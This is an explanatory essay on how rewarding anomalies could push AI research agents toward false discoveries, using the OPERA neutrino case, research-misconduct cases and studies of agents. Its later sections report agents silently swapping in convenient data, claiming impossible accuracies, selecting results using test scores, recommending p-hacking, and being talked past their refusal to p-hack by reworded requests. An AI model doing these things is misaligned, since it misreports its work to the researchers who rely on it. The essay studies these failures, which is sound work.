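A designer can reduce the problem by calculating surprisal from a heavy-tailed curve. On one of the curves that Bailey uses for comparison, a five-sigma deviation would earn 3.3 nats and a ten-sigma deviation would earn 4.6. The larger error would still earn more, but the gap would be much smaller.

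### Trying many analyses

Selective reporting can produce false anomalies even with a perfectly good microscope. If each analysis has a probability α of giving a false anomaly by chance, and the analyses are independent, the probability of at least one false anomaly in m analyses is

1 − (1 − α)^m

For α = 0.01 and m = 40, the chance of at least one false positive is 33%. An agent that ran 40 analyses for each of the 10,000 tests, and reported the best result from each test, could make about 3,300 false claims and at most 10 true ones. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real increase would be smaller. But an AI agent can run extra analyses with almost no effort, as Fa and Culjak (2026) point out in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*.

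Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) simulated a search through 50 classes of data, 40 of which contained no signal. With a 5% threshold and no correction for the number of classes, 85% of the simulated searches flagged at least one empty class, close to the 87% the formula gives. Dividing the threshold by the number of classes (the Bonferroni correction) reduced this to 4%, but the corrected searches found an average of only 3.4 of the 10 real signals.

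Grosso and colleagues trace the five-sigma convention to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. At the time, researchers searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. By chance alone, several would reach four sigma every year, but one would reach five sigma only about every 35 years.

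People were also poor at judging by eye whether a bump in a histogram was a real signal. A program called GAME mixed an experimenter's real histogram with a hundred simulated ones that contained no signal. The first experimenter to try it picked two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed his own.

Physicists can now calculate the correction for a single search. The local p-value is the probability that chance would produce such a large excess at one particular mass, and the global p-value is the probability that it would produce an excess that large anywhere in the range searched. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) showed how to estimate it from a small set of simulations instead of the around ten million that the direct method needs. When the ATLAS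 experiment discovered the Higgs boson, a trial factor of about 100 reduced the significance from 5.9 to 5.1 sigma.

The caution has been worthwhile. ATLAS and another experiment, CMS, later saw an excess near 750 GeV, at 3.9 and 3.4 sigma respectively. The excess disappeared when more data came in, as *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) recounts.

Grosso and colleagues recommend treating broad searches for anomalies as screening. A search would flag anything above three sigma after correction, and researchers would then test it on fresh data against the full five-sigma standard. An anomaly reward given at the first stage would go to results that had not yet been tested on fresh data.

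Correcting for multiple analyses might be easier with AI agents than with people. Ioannidis notes that readers usually can't find out how many analyses a research team tried before the one it published. A scaffold can record every analysis an agent runs, so the designer can count them and adjust the reward.

### What five sigma leaves out

Neither the trial factor nor the five-sigma threshold corrects for a microscope that reads too high. A p-value is the probability of a chance fluctuation, and physicists calculate it assuming they have described their instrument and its uncertainties correctly.

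Suppose every friction reading is too high by half its stated uncertainty. Averaging 100 readings makes the uncertainty ten times smaller, so the error becomes a five-sigma anomaly. With 400 readings, it reaches ten sigma. A trial factor of 100 then makes no practical difference, because multiplying the p-value by 100 still leaves it close to zero.

The high threshold leaves some margin for underestimated uncertainties, which *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) gives as one of the reasons for it. If systematic uncertainties dominate a result and are really twice as large as stated, five sigma becomes 2.5. But the margin doesn't cover a fault nobody has thought of, which could be any size. According to *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013), the significance of a result is not designed to compensate for systematic errors in the model. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox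 and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) also points out that many physicists no longer know that five sigma began as a crude correction for many trials.

Lyons would set the threshold according to how surprising a claim is and how vulnerable it is to systematic error. He suggests three sigma for a process the standard theory already predicts, and more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos. This makes sense for chance errors but helps less with systematic ones, because their distribution has a heavy tail and many will clear the higher threshold too.

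Better statistics cannot solve this problem. Ioannidis (2007), replying to critics under the same title as his original paper, showed that when chance errors disappear and power becomes perfect, the share of true claims can still be no higher than

1 − u / (R + u)

where u is the bias and R is the ratio of real violations to correct predictions among the tests. In the running example, R is about 0.001. With a bias of 1%, the most that perfect statistics could achieve is 9% true claims.

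### Where the argument weakens

Among those critics, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but objected that Ioannidis's model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence. The count of 108 claims similarly treats a result that barely crosses the threshold the same as an overwhelming one. This is a serious flaw for chance errors, because a stronger result is much better evidence, but it matters less for systematic errors, where a larger deviation may only mean a larger fault.

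The conclusion also depends on how often artifacts occur. If they occur in only one test in 10,000, the agent makes 8 true claims and about 1 false one. Tripling the artifact rate then raises its reward only from 9 to 11. An easy check that catches 99% of artifacts before claims are rewarded would have the same effect on the original agent.

The reward also favours errors less if true anomalies are common, as they may be in a young field with poorly tested theories. With 1,000 real violations in 10,000 tests, the agent makes 800 true claims and 90 false ones. Tripling the artifact rate adds 180 rewarded claims, but detecting every violation adds 200, so the agent now earns slightly more reward by improving detection than by producing more artifacts.

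Results are easiest to check in mathematics, where software can verify a formal proof step by step. An agent can try wild ideas there because the software will reject a faulty proof. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) note in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that physics has no equivalent, and that physicists often learn only in hindsight whether an analysis was correct.

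## How did the faster-than-light neutrino result come about, and how was it resolved?

In September 2011, physicists reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had reached a laboratory in central Italy about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light could have. The discrepancy had a statistical significance of six sigma, but it was caused by a badly connected optical fibre, which made the neutrinos appear to arrive early. A second fault had hidden part of the error.

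The OPERA collaboration, which made the measurement, published its calibrations in detail and revised the same paper as it learned more. Readers can therefore trace the error step by step and work out how large an anomaly reward would have been at each date.

### Timing a neutrino

Neutrinos rarely interact with matter, so a beam of them can pass straight through the Earth's crust. CERN made its beam by firing protons at a graphite target. The collisions produced short-lived particles that decayed into neutrinos, and a tiny fraction of these interacted in or near OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain. OPERA's purpose was to detect neutrinos changing from one type into another, and measuring their speed was a side project.

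Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, compared two times of flight:

δt = time light would need − time the neutrinos took

A positive δt means that the neutrinos arrived early.

The time light would take depends only on distance. The team measured 731,278 metres from a detector on CERN's proton beam to the reference point in OPERA, give or take 20 centimetres. Most of that uncertainty came from transferring the position underground from GPS markers at the two ends of a motorway tunnel. Light would cover the distance in about 2.44 million nanoseconds, and an error of 20 centimetres would change that by 0.7 nanoseconds. The distance would have had to be wrong by 18 metres to explain the whole effect.

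Measuring the second time required synchronised clocks 730 km apart. Standard GPS receivers were accurate only to about 100 nanoseconds, so in 2008 the team installed an identical pair of better ones, each with a caesium atomic clock. The pair compared signals from the same satellites at the same moment. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated the receivers. In 2011 its German counterpart checked the link with a portable device and found an offset of 2.3 nanoseconds, which the team corrected.

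The receiver at Gran Sasso stood on the surface, but OPERA was deep underground. Every millisecond, a pulse from the surface clock travelled down an 8.3 km optical fibre to OPERA's master clock. The trip took about 41,000 nanoseconds, so the time underground lagged by that amount and the analysts had to add it back. Other cables and circuits at both ends also caused delays.

| Delay | Value used in 2011 | Stated uncertainty |
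|---|---|---|
| CERN's central clock to the beam electronics | 10,085 ns | 2 ns |
| Trigger for the beam recorder | 30 ns | 1 ns |
| Proton-beam detector to the recorder | 580 ns | 5 ns |
| Surface clock to OPERA's master clock, by fibre | 40,996 ns | 1 ns |
| Master clock to the detector electronics | 4,263 ns | 1 ns |
| Processing of the clock signal | 24.5 ns | 1 ns |
| Detector's response to a neutrino | 59.6 ns | about 4 ns |

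An error in any of these values is systematic, because it shifts δt by the same number of nanoseconds for every neutrino.

The OPERA team also could not tell which proton had produced a given neutrino, because the protons came in pulses lasting 10,500 nanoseconds. The team therefore recorded the intensity profile of every pulse that led to a detection and added up the profiles. It then shifted the neutrinos' arrival times until they best fitted the combined profile. With 16,111 neutrinos, the fit determined the shift to within 6.9 nanoseconds.

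The team also worked blind, so that nobody could steer the analysis towards a preferred answer. It first used incomplete calibrations from 2006, which made the neutrinos appear to arrive an implausible 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. It applied the corrections, which came to 987.8 nanoseconds, only after settling the new calibrations. Blinding protects against bias in the analysis, but it can't reveal a wrong calibration.

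The final result was

δt = 60.7 ± 6.9 (statistical) ± 7.4 (systematic) ns

The two uncertainties combine to 10.1 nanoseconds, which makes the result six sigma. The neutrinos seemed to exceed the speed of light by about 25 parts in a million. Splitting the data by day and night, by season and by energy revealed no significant differences. These comparisons would not reveal a fixed timing error, because it would shift all the measurements equally.

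### How OPERA presented the result

Adam and colleagues were cautious in the paper, writing that they could not explain the effect by any known systematic uncertainty and would keep looking for unknown ones. They added, "We deliberately do not attempt any theoretical or phenomenological interpretation of the results."

On 23 September, Autiero (2011), OPERA's physics coordinator, presented the measurement at a CERN seminar on behalf of 160 physicists from 11 countries. *Neutrino OPERA experiments*, published that month by Science in the net under the name of OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, explained that OPERA went public to collect ideas and prompt independent measurements. It also expressed hope that these would confirm the effect.

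Some members of the collaboration thought the announcement was premature and declined to sign the September paper. The November revision added some names to the author list and removed others, but we can't tell why from the list alone.

### Reasons for doubt before anyone found a fault

Physicists had good grounds for scepticism within weeks. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili et al., 2012) summarises an argument by the theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow. A charged particle that moves through water faster than light does loses energy by emitting a glow called Cherenkov radiation. Cohen and Glashow calculated that neutrinos moving faster than light in a vacuum should lose energy in a similar way, mainly by producing pairs of electrons and positrons.

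The high-energy neutrinos should then have lost much of their energy on the way to Italy. But OPERA detected many of them. In the September data, half of the measured sample was above 20 GeV, and that half had an average energy of 43 GeV. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory and beam, searched for the electron–positron pairs and found none. Under Cohen and Glashow's theory, this meant that neutrinos could exceed the speed of light by at most 2.5 parts in 100 million, about a thousandth of the excess OPERA had reported.

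The argument depends on energy and momentum being conserved in the usual way, so it could not rule out every theory of faster-than-light neutrinos. But accepting OPERA's result would have required giving up more than the rule that nothing travels faster than light.

Earlier measurements gave mixed evidence. In 1987, detectors on Earth recorded neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away. With the excess speed that OPERA reported, they would have arrived roughly four years before the light, but they arrived within hours of it. Those neutrinos had about a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, so the effect could still have been real if it grew with energy. MINOS, an American experiment with a similar baseline, had reported in 2007 that its neutrinos were slightly faster than light, but the difference was only 1.8 sigma, which is consistent with the speed of light.

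### The November repeat

Many critics suspected that the long proton pulses had caused an error. If the profile of protons leaving CERN differed slightly from the profile of neutrinos reaching Italy, aligning the two could give the wrong travel time. CERN therefore sent much shorter pulses from 22 October to 6 November 2011. Each was about 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds from the next, so the team could match every neutrino to its own pulse without curve fitting.

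The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual, and OPERA kept only 20 neutrinos from the two weeks. Adam and colleagues reported that these arrived an average of 62.1 ± 3.7 nanoseconds early (statistical error only). Their reanalysis of the original data gave 57.8 nanoseconds and raised the significance to 6.2 sigma.

The repeat ruled out errors in the curve fitting and made several other explanations unlikely, such as the target heating up during a long pulse. The abstract of the revised paper therefore stated that the test had "confirmed" the result. But the 20 neutrinos had reached the same detector and were timed using the same GPS link, fibre and master clock, so a 73-nanosecond error in the fibre delay would have affected them as much as the original 15,000.

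The second result looked even more convincing than the first because its statistical error was small. But the test precisely measured the combined effect of the neutrinos' speed and the timing error, and could not separate the two.

### A badly connected fibre and a fast clock

After the 2011 run ended, the team measured the fibre delay again, using a two-way method it had relied on throughout the experiment. Let t_A be the unknown delay along the normal path and t_B the delay along a spare fibre. Sending a signal down both and comparing arrival times gives t_A − t_B. Sending it down the normal path and back up the spare gives t_A + t_B. Half the sum of the two measurements is t_A, whatever the value of t_B.

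The delay measured in early December was about 73 nanoseconds longer than before. In the corrected version of their paper, dated July 2012, Adam and colleagues explain that the fibre was not properly connected to the master clock, so less light reached the receiver. The receiver turned each light pulse into a voltage and registered the pulse when the voltage crossed a threshold. With less light, the voltage rose more slowly and crossed the threshold later. When the team restored the connection, the delay returned to within about 1.5 nanoseconds of its 2006 value.

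The extra delay made OPERA's clock run 73 nanoseconds late. An event at time t therefore received a time stamp of t − 73 nanoseconds, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive early.

The other fault worked in the opposite direction. The master clock's oscillator ran 0.124 parts per million too fast, and the system reset its count only every 0.6 seconds. Between resets, the error built up to

0.124 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.6 s ≈ 74 ns

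The error in a neutrino's time stamp grew from almost zero just after a reset to 74 nanoseconds too late just before the next one. The late stamps made neutrinos look slower, which offset part of the fibre's effect. Correcting both faults reduced δt by about 51 nanoseconds in the main data and 64 nanoseconds in the short-pulse test. If the fibre contributed 73 nanoseconds in each case and nothing else changed, the clock error had offset about 22 nanoseconds in the main data and 9 nanoseconds in the short-pulse test.

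The value used for the fibre's delay was wrong by about 73 times its stated uncertainty of 1 nanosecond. It had been accurate when the team measured it in 2006. The team later checked it with a portable atomic clock, in April 2008 according to the November paper or June 2007 according to the corrected one. The September paper did not date these measurements, so readers could not tell how old they were. Over the same period, the team was much more careful with the main timing delay at CERN, measuring it three times in two years and monitoring it continuously from July 2011.

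### Dating the fault with cosmic rays

Cosmic rays and a third detector provided the evidence that the connection found to be bad in December 2011 had been bad since 2009, when the neutrino data began. The discovery alone did not prove this.

LVD, a detector for neutrinos from exploding stars, stood about 160 metres from OPERA in the same laboratory. Cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere produce muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. A few of these muons travel almost horizontally through a thinner part of the mountain, crossing OPERA first and LVD roughly half a microsecond later. If OPERA's time stamps shift 73 nanoseconds too early while LVD's stay correct, the trip between the detectors appears to take 73 nanoseconds longer.

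*Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) reports 306 such muons from about 1,200 days of data, or one every four days. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) used them in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* to compare the two detectors' clocks from mid-2007 to March 2012. The apparent travel time jumped around August 2008, stayed level for more than three years, and dropped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fibre. The jump was 73.2 ± 9 nanoseconds, which agrees with the direct measurement of the fibre.

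The muon data also showed that the oscillator ran fast. OPERA's time stamps drifted by 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second within each clock cycle, compared with 124 nanoseconds per second in the laboratory test.

This is unusually good evidence because the muons did not come from CERN, so neither the speed of CERN's neutrinos nor the distance to Geneva could have affected the comparison. By the September announcement, the two detectors had already collected most of the data, including three years of the shift, but nobody had yet used the muons to check OPERA's clock.

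### A second detector in the same beam

ICARUS recorded seven neutrino events from the short-pulse run. Antonello and colleagues reported in March 2012 that

δt = 0.3 ± 4.9 (statistical) ± 9.0 (systematic) ns

This agrees with the speed of light. Seven events were enough to test the effect because it was several times larger than the combined uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds.

ICARUS was only partly independent of OPERA. The two experiments shared a beam, timing equipment at CERN, a GPS link and much of the distance survey. But ICARUS had its own liquid-argon detector and electronics, and it received the laboratory's clock signal through a separate path, whose delay its team had measured in December 2011.

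OPERA and ICARUS detected neutrinos from the same pulses. If the neutrinos had really travelled faster than light, or if the measured distance had been wrong by enough to explain the effect, ICARUS should have seen the early arrival too. It would probably also have seen it if the fault had been in the GPS link, which the two experiments shared. ICARUS saw no early arrival, which pointed to a problem in OPERA alone.

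OPERA's investigators had already found the bad connection by mid-February, before ICARUS confirmed their explanation. At the end of March, Ereditato resigned as spokesperson and Autiero as physics coordinator, after a no-confidence vote fell short of the majority needed to remove them.

In July, Adam and colleagues gave OPERA's corrected value:

δt = 6.5 ± 7.4 (statistical) +8.3/−8.0 (systematic) ns

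The corrected short-pulse test gave −1.9 ± 3.7 nanoseconds, and a separate timing system inside OPERA gave −0.8 ± 3.5 nanoseconds for the same run. ICARUS measured again in May with 25 events, and *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports 0.10 ± 0.67 ± 2.39 nanoseconds. This difference from light's travel time is less than a twentieth of the total uncertainty.

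### What an anomaly reward would have paid

Suppose an anomaly reward based on surprisal had paid for each result as it came out.

| Date | Work | Deviation from the speed of light | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | OPERA's first paper | 6.0 sigma | 20 nats |
| November 2011 | OPERA's revision | 6.2 sigma | 21.3 nats |
| December 2011 to February 2012 | Tracing the fibre and clock faults | none | 0 |
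| March 2012 | ICARUS's first speed measurement | 0.03 sigma | 0.02 nats |
| June 2012 | Muon comparison | none | 0 |
| July 2012 | OPERA's corrected paper | 0.6 sigma | 0.6 nats |

The two wrong results would have earned 41 nats, and all the work that corrected them less than one. The November reward is more worrying because a replication requirement that accepted any repeat of the experiment would have been met that month. Requiring a different detector and a separately calibrated clock would have prevented this.

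Bayesian surprise would have done better if the observer had considered timing faults. Suppose an observer gives a one in a million chance that neutrinos can outrun light, and a one in a hundred chance that the experiment has an unnoticed fault of about the size needed to produce the result. If both explain the data equally well, the September result raises the observer's belief in faster-than-light neutrinos only to about one in 10,000, and the surprise about that claim is around 0.0004 nats. For an observer who never thought of a fault, it could have been as high as 13.5 nats.

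The sceptical observer would have given the same small reward in September even if the neutrinos really had travelled faster than light, because the data would have looked the same. A larger reward would have had to wait for evidence that could distinguish a real effect from a measurement error, such as ICARUS's.

OPERA's error was an artifact, but probably not a manufactured anomaly. The bad connection dates from 2008, before the neutrino data, and nothing suggests that the hope of a discovery caused it. The people involved remeasured the fibre even though doing so did them some harm. An agent rewarded according to the table would have risked losing the 21.3 nats from November by doing the same.

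Reporting the anomaly still had some value. The two faults shifted the measurement in opposite directions, and if they had cancelled out, OPERA would have found neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. Probably nobody would have questioned that result, and the fibre might have stayed badly connected for years.

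## In what ways do people and AI research agents produce false anomalies?

A false anomaly can come from a poorly maintained instrument, mishandled data, selective reporting or an invented value. Each leaves different evidence, so a check that catches one may miss the others. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between false findings caused by poor methods and those caused by pressure to reach a particular answer, but an anomaly reward is the same for both.

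### Neglected instruments

The simplest way to get a false anomaly is to neglect the equipment. A researcher skips a calibration, leaves a worn tip on a microscope, or relies on an old correction, as OPERA did with its fibre delay. The recorded readings are still real, and the code that analyses them may be correct.

This kind of error depends on the equipment rather than the thing under study. A drifting friction microscope reads too high on every material, and the error grows the longer the microscope goes without calibration. The best check is to measure a reference sample of known friction before and after each session, or to measure the same surface with a second microscope. Rerunning the analysis code won't help, because the error is already in the raw data.

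There is little evidence on how well AI agents look after instruments, since most have worked only with software and data files. One encouraging case comes from Meta, where an agent helps staff interpret A/B tests, experiments that compare versions of a product on different groups of users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent investigated an odd-looking metric and found in ten minutes that the system was double-counting on days when experiment versions changed. But somebody had asked the agent to find the cause, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have checked unprompted.

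### Mishandled data

Analysis can still turn sound readings into an artifact. An analyst may exclude inconvenient readings or replace the intended data with something easier to handle. Another common fault, in machine learning, is leakage. Researchers fit a model to training data, tune it on validation data and measure its performance on separate test data. If information from the test data reaches the model during fitting or tuning, its test score will be too high.

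The evidence is usually in the code and the record counts. A filter may have been added after the first result, or the analysis may use 2,000 records when the laboratory supplied 10,000. An auditor can compare the two counts and rerun the analysis on all 10,000. The most direct check for leakage is to test the finished model on data collected after it was built.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (*Beyond Execution*, 2026) found such substitutions when they had agents reproduce published machine-learning experiments in 30 long runs. When an experiment was hard to run, agents sometimes used less data or shortened the training without reporting it. Sometimes they replaced a component that had failed to learn with a function that already contained the answer. The altered programs finish without an error and print plausible numbers, so checking that the code runs doesn't reveal the changes. The researchers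 therefore also compare the structure of the agent's code with the published method.

### Selective reporting and the Majorana plateau

In 2018, a group led by Leo Kouwenhoven at Delft University of Technology published evidence in *Nature* for Majorana particles, which are their own antiparticles. Here they were collective states of electrons in a tiny wire, and physicists hoped to build quantum computers from them. Theory predicted that the wire's conductance would settle at 2e²/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant, and the paper showed a plateau at that value.

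Two other physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, later obtained more of the raw data and found that the paper had left out measurements that didn't fit. The group retracted it in March 2021 and apologised for insufficient scientific rigour. According to the retraction notice, some points fell outside the error bars once the group plotted the full range of settings. Four outside physicists who examined the case found no evidence of fabrication. They thought the group had most likely been caught up in the excitement and failed to see data that didn't fit its goal.

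The plateau agreed with a theoretical prediction, so it wasn't an anomaly. But researchers can select data to match any target, including one far from the textbook value. Readings or analyses that are in the laboratory's files but not in the paper can reveal this selection. To find them, a reviewer needs the whole record, or an analysis plan that the researchers registered before they saw the data.

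### Fabrication and Ranga Dias's superconductors

In October 2020, Ranga Dias's group at the University of Rochester reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen conducted electricity without resistance at 15 °C and more than two million times atmospheric pressure. In March 2023, the group claimed superconductivity in a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen at 21 °C and only about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure.

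The physicists Jorge Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel analysed magnetic readings from the group's 2020 work and found that one set was the sum of a smooth curve and a series of equal steps, which is hard to explain as a real measurement. Resistance curves in the group's 2021 paper on manganese disulfide closely resembled curves for a different material in Dias's doctoral thesis.

*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in September 2022, over the authors' objections, because of the way they had subtracted a background signal. It retracted the 2023 paper in November 2023, after eight of the 11 authors said that it misdescribed the materials, the measurements and the data processing. Rochester's first three inquiries found no misconduct. A full investigation by outside scientists, requested by the US National Science Foundation, ended in February 2024. The investigators examined 16 allegations and concluded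 that Dias had probably committed misconduct in every case, including fabricating data. Dias has denied wrongdoing.

The surest check for fabrication is to ask for the instrument's original files and compare them with the published figures. Copied curves and unnatural noise can raise suspicion earlier. A failed replication by another laboratory can reveal that a result is false, but can't by itself show whether the result was invented or an honest mistake.

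### AI systems that beat an impossible score

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper. The systems had to build a program that learned a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. The researchers invented this task so that the systems could not have seen it in their training data.

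To detect leakage, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score would have to be an artifact.

In seven of 40 runs, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the dataset they had been given or generated their own data. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and generated data in another, and disclosed neither in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 did one or the other in five runs, and its papers did not always mention it. It reported 100% accuracy in three of those five runs and 97.5% in a fourth, although the highest possible scores were 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data in any of the 40 runs.

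Those four results are small-scale anomalies. Each came from the wrong data and contradicts, by a wide margin, a prediction that was certainly correct. A reward for anomalies would have been highest for these runs. The systems had no such reward, and Luo and colleagues attribute the substitutions to internal feedback that seemed to favour convenient solutions with high scores.

A second test concerned selective reporting. Both systems try several experiments and use a scoring step to decide which to pursue or report. The researchers gave this step sets of five finished experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. If the scoring step had not used test scores, its choices would have stayed about the same.

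| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

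Each column covers 200 trials. The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results in almost half of the trials with reversed scores. Selecting the highest of several noisy test scores tends to make the result look better than it is. But the designers bear much of the blame, because they gave the scoring step access to the test results.

When two equally valid metrics disagreed, neither system consistently reported the more flattering one. The order of the metrics in the prompt seemed to affect the choice more than how flattering each result was. However, The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it could see the best previous score on each. It made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five groups of datasets when it could see those scores, compared with 18% when it could not.

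Luo and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could detect these faults in a set of projects, half of which were faulty. Given only the finished papers, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it also flagged 30% of the sound projects. At that rate, if only one project in six were faulty, about two in three of its warnings would be false alarms.

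### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge found that only 21 of the 135 submissions met its integrity standard, but the study suggests that outright fabrication is less common than this low pass rate makes it appear.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions against the agents' own files. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the correct result. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. They found no source for the other six.

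After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place. One paper gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum operation, but the number came from a line recording how many seconds a step took. Other papers presented a standard deviation as an average, or credited the new method with the result of the method it was supposed to beat. The six missing numbers may not have been invented either, because an agent could have calculated a value without saving it or taken one from earlier literature.

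Searching the files for a reported number accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them appeared somewhere in the files. The team therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. Of the 85 numbers this program certified, 78 had the correct source. But it certified only about a third of all the correctly sourced numbers, so a number that fails the check is often correctly sourced.

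The team's labels do not record whether the misplaced numbers made the papers' claims look stronger, which matters for an anomaly reward. If the mistakes were random, some would hide real effects and others would create false ones, so the reward would encourage sloppy record-keeping in the same way that it encourages skipping calibration.

### Language models that p-hack

P-hacking means trying analyses until one is statistically significant and reporting only that one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) gives the example of Brian Wansink, whose research on eating shaped public policy until investigators found that much of it depended on repeatedly slicing and reanalysing the data. The paper also describes a newer form, in which a researcher who uses a language model to label data rewords the prompt or adjusts the model's temperature (which controls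 how random its answers are) until an effect appears.

Agents sometimes help people do this. Daley and colleagues report that in a number of sessions at Meta, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. One user asked whether any seven-day period was significant. Even if a change to the product did nothing, checking each of the four separate weeks in a four-week test at the usual 5% threshold gives a 19% chance that at least one will look significant. Checking overlapping periods as well raises the chance further.

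At Meta, ordinary code calculates every quantity in the agent's results, so the agent has little opportunity to make one up. It could still p-hack by choosing a favourable week and reporting the real numbers from it. The company now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods and for exclusions made after seeing the results. Daley and colleagues cite *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026), by Asher and colleagues, as showing that people can get around a coding agent's refusal to p-hack by reframing the request.

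*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) studied the effect of asking for a particular result in the prompt. Claude Code and Codex tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs under each version of the prompt. One version told them to choose, from several defensible approaches, the one whose result best matched the hypothesis.

The prompt changed Claude Code's verdicts but not its underlying estimates. A blog post about the research, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), says that support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, mainly because the agent omitted decision rules rather than loosening them. In 5 of 20 runs, up from 1, Codex counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures was significant. Across 193 analytical decisions, the changes in the two agents' behaviour were essentially uncorrelated. A detector that works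 on one agent might therefore miss p-hacking by another.

Agents can also be selective without being asked. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen at Epoch AI, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the out-of-scope selection.

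Researchers can erase an agent's memory of an analysis and run it again, which they can't do with a person. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes rerunning the same agent on resampled versions of the data and counting how often it chooses a given analysis when that analysis looks favourable. Suppose the friction agent reports a particular comparison only when it is significant. The repeated runs would reveal this and help a statistician correct the result.

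### Agents that gave up their best claims

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8.

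The reviewers rejected both papers, but Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data or experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents had started with more marketable claims and abandoned them for negative results. One agent tested a rival method and overturned its own paper's main claim.

The agents also caught some errors. Five times, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misreported a result. The main agent had been told to double-check this work and found the problem each time. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. Many of the researchers' collaborators had predicted worse behaviour, with 7 of the 11 who answered the question expecting p-hacking or cherry-picking.

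Still, this is a small study with a narrow definition of reward hacking. Some collaborators argued that settling too early on a negative result was a similar problem. One of the agents tried several ways to detect changes in data, failed, and argued that no such detector could exist. A reviewer of the other paper thought its results clearly came from post hoc choices.

### Why the findings differ

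Opus 4.8 was also tested in *Into the Unknown*, where none of its 15 submissions met the integrity standard. This does not necessarily contradict the findings of Kirgis and colleagues, because a paper could fail that standard by reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, even if nobody was trying to make the result more attractive. The grades also depended on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge re-grade 30 submissions, it passed 12, whereas the original judge had passed 6.

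The agents also faced different kinds of pressure. The scoring steps Luo and colleagues tested could favour high test scores, while some of Meta's users wanted significant results. The agents in the two case studies instead narrowed their claims and added caveats in response to AI reviewers that kept criticising weak claims. These agents also used small or synthetic datasets, but were open enough about it for the human reviewers to criticise the choice. The two systems Luo and colleagues tested ran on older models, which may explain part of the difference.

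All these studies concern ordinary research tasks, such as machine-learning experiments, product tests and social science. None rewarded agents for contradicting physical laws or trained agents on such a reward, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how often an agent trained on an anomaly reward would manufacture anomalies.

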